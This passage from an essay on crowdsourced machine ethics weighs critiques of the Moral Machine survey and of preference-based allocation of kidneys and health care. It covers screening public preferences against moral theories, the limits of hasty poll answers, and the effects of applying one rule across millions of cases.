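A designer also chooses which features respondents see. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, objects to the Moral Machine's use of fitness and social status. Jaques argues that the game's categories don't track anyone's value to society, since many homeless people are combat veterans, and "criminal" covers both a mass murderer and someone convicted of using marijuana. Nobody could calculate social value, because a kind young doctor may save the life of a future dictator. Even if someone could, it would be wrong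 in Jaques's view to rank people by it, because moral and political theory start from the assumption that people are equals.

Jaques argues that the game influences players' answers. This responds to a defence a survey designer could make, that measuring a prejudice is different from endorsing it and that policymakers need to know what the public thinks. When the only visible difference between two people is that one is fit and the other is large, the question leads players to think that fitness matters and gives them nothing else to use. The players' answers on social status support this, because they favoured executives in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment when they could set a slider.

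Legal and moral limits can come before the vote, so that the public decides only what those limits leave open. Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure of this kind, in which researchers first screen the survey data for signs that the answers depend on wording, passing moods or an unrepresentative sample. Policymakers, ethicists, other experts and members of the public then compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. They discard any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is, and give more weight to one that several theories support, because more people can accept the reasons for it.

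They apply the procedure to the Moral Machine. In the table below, the Kantian column follows the German ethics commission's version of the idea that everyone has equal dignity. Under contractualism, the right rule is the one people would choose if they did not know whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian, a man or a woman.

| Players' preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
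|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Not by steering into people who were not involved | Yes | Yes |
| Save the young before the old | No | Yes | Plausibly |
| Save women before men | No | No | No |

All three theories reject the preference for women, so the car should ignore it. Age is harder because the theories disagree about it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for such cases, but they suggest giving more weight to the theories that better reflect public opinion, in which case the poll would help to settle the question.

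The limits may leave little to vote on. If cars must put people before animals and ignore personal characteristics, as the German commission proposed, only four of the Moral Machine's nine factors remain: the number of people, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are in the car, and whether the car has to swerve. The public would still have real disagreements to settle. Freedman and colleagues gave their respondents an even smaller role, breaking ties between equally large sets of transplants. Such a narrow use is much easier to defend than letting votes decide everything.

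Screening is also harder than it sounds. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data to be fairly robust, partly because players who relied only on the pictures answered like those who read the descriptions. But both groups had the same two options, so this comparison could not show that most people choose equal treatment when they can, as Bigman and Gray found.

### Quick answers and considered judgements

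Even on questions that are properly open, people may not have thought enough for their votes to decide the answer. The philosopher Hubert Etienne makes this objection to the Moral Machine. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises his argument that players gave their first reactions without reasoning, and quotes him as writing that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". People normally settle moral disagreements through debate, but a poll records only their choices. In a talk also called *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne described computational social choice as a great danger to democracies.

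*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines (2022)* objects that using philosophers' thought experiments to validate a machine's decisions misuses them. A philosopher who asks whether to divert a trolley usually wants to find out which principle explains our reaction. The argument starts from that reaction, and someone may end up rejecting that reaction for a good enough reason.

Rogowski and John show how much thought a serious answer can require. Someone asked how much worse deafness is than good health should consider how deafness would affect her mood, her plans and the people around her. She may also misjudge how well she would adapt. In real life, people facing a decision such as elective surgery usually ask doctors and relatives for advice, and often change their minds as a result. A respondent who clicks through a survey in a few minutes doesn't think through these effects, ask for advice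 or reconsider her answer.

Rogowski and John would instead ask which spending rule everyone covered by a health plan could accept, because an average can describe preferences that nobody holds. If half the members care only about living longer and the other half only about freedom from pain, the average member cares equally about both, but no such member exists. Survey respondents would judge what is fair, which may go against their own interests. An adult without children, for example, might think that the plan should treat children with severe hereditary diseases before it pays for her yoga course. Representatives of the people affected would discuss the criteria, and the survey would serve as a check on the weights they chose.

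Discussion has its own problems. Baum notes that groups can fall into groupthink or favour their own members, and that philosophers working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Discussion may also fail to produce full agreement. Rogowski and John admit that agreement becomes less likely the more a rule disadvantages a particular group, and those are the cases in which a hospital most needs guidance.

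Members of the Moral Machine team accept much of this criticism. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they write that nobody should translate the data directly into policy or hand it to engineers to program into cars. They want the results to inform the experts who make the rules. Experts may know the facts better, but they still have to learn what the public cares about, and their usual methods have flaws too. Telephone polls reach only people who answer the phone, and few citizens know when a government agency is inviting comments on a new regulation. Awad and colleagues add that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, it would be useless if people disliked it so much that they refused to use the cars.

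This modest role avoids most of Harris's and Etienne's objections, since nothing is permitted just because the public favors it. But the line between informing a decision and making it is not always clear. The team observes that the German commission endorsed programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also forbade offsetting one victim against another, and it is hard to do both. They suggest that policymakers could use public preferences as a tiebreaker in such cases. The vote would then decide a question on which the experts were stuck. The argument from fairness is strongest in these cases, because neither side can claim that expertise has settled the matter, but hasty answers would also do the most harm.

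### One rule in millions of cases

A program that tells cars when to swerve applies the same choice wherever the situation arises. As Jaques puts it, "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," and a choice that seems reasonable in a single case can make a terrible policy. If all cars were programmed to hit an elderly person rather than a child, cars in a supermarket car park full of running children would keep veering towards older shoppers, who would soon have to stay at home. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road than on the pavement. And if cars gave less protection to jaywalkers, some people would be killed for committing a minor offence.

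Someone who judges one accident at a time sees none of this. Thinking about policies also brings in options the dilemmas leave out. Jaques suggests guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines, which would prevent many of these situations, and perhaps a random choice in those that remain. Asking people to compare whole policies, as Johnston and colleagues did for hospital beds, would partly answer this objection.

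A single rule also repeats its mistakes. Suppose that each surgeon wrongly passes over a patient 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that a program always wrongly passes over one type of patient in ten. On average they make equally many mistakes. But if a patient ought to come first for each of five kidneys, the chance that five different surgeons all pass her over is 1 in 100,000, while the chance that the program passes her over all five times is 1 in 10, because it applies the same rule to her each time. Real surgeons share training and prejudices, so their mistakes overlap more than this, but a patient whom one hospital turns down can still try another.

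A uniform rule could also make today's mistakes last longer. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, describe the industry's standard approach as looking for moral consensus and encoding it. Moral change has often begun with a few people acting against the consensus, which a doctor can do but a program that follows the majority can't.

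Letting owners choose their own car's settings would restore variety. Savulescu and colleagues reject this because people would choose to protect themselves, as members of the Moral Machine team had found when they asked people which car they would buy. If everyone bought a car that put its passengers first, they would all be in more danger as pedestrians.

Etienne would leave moral decisions to human drivers, because a machine can't bear responsibility for them. That is possible only in cars that have a driver. For driverless cars, somebody has to write the rules, and even an instruction to brake and stay in lane is a rule about who bears the risk. Kidney exchanges can't return to case-by-case judgement either, because no doctor could search all the possible swaps by hand.

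One argument for a single rule is that human decisions often differ for no good reason. Rogowski and John point out that when a health service has no explicit criteria, doctors and committees still ration care, but they do it unpredictably, and patients with the most urgent needs may miss out. If the rule is published, patients know what to expect and can challenge it. Researchers can also test it on thousands of simulated cases before it affects anyone. Jaques's car park is a test of this kind, and it requires a rule stated in advance, so it could not be run on the unstated habits of human drivers.

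A program is also easier to correct than a thousand surgeons, who would each have to change their habits. Once someone discovers that the program always passes over the same type of patient, a single update can fix the problem everywhere. But someone has to look for the mistake and have the authority to act on it. The mistake won't show up in the original votes if the voters shared the prejudice behind it, so a hospital would need to track which patients lose out and give them a way to appeal.
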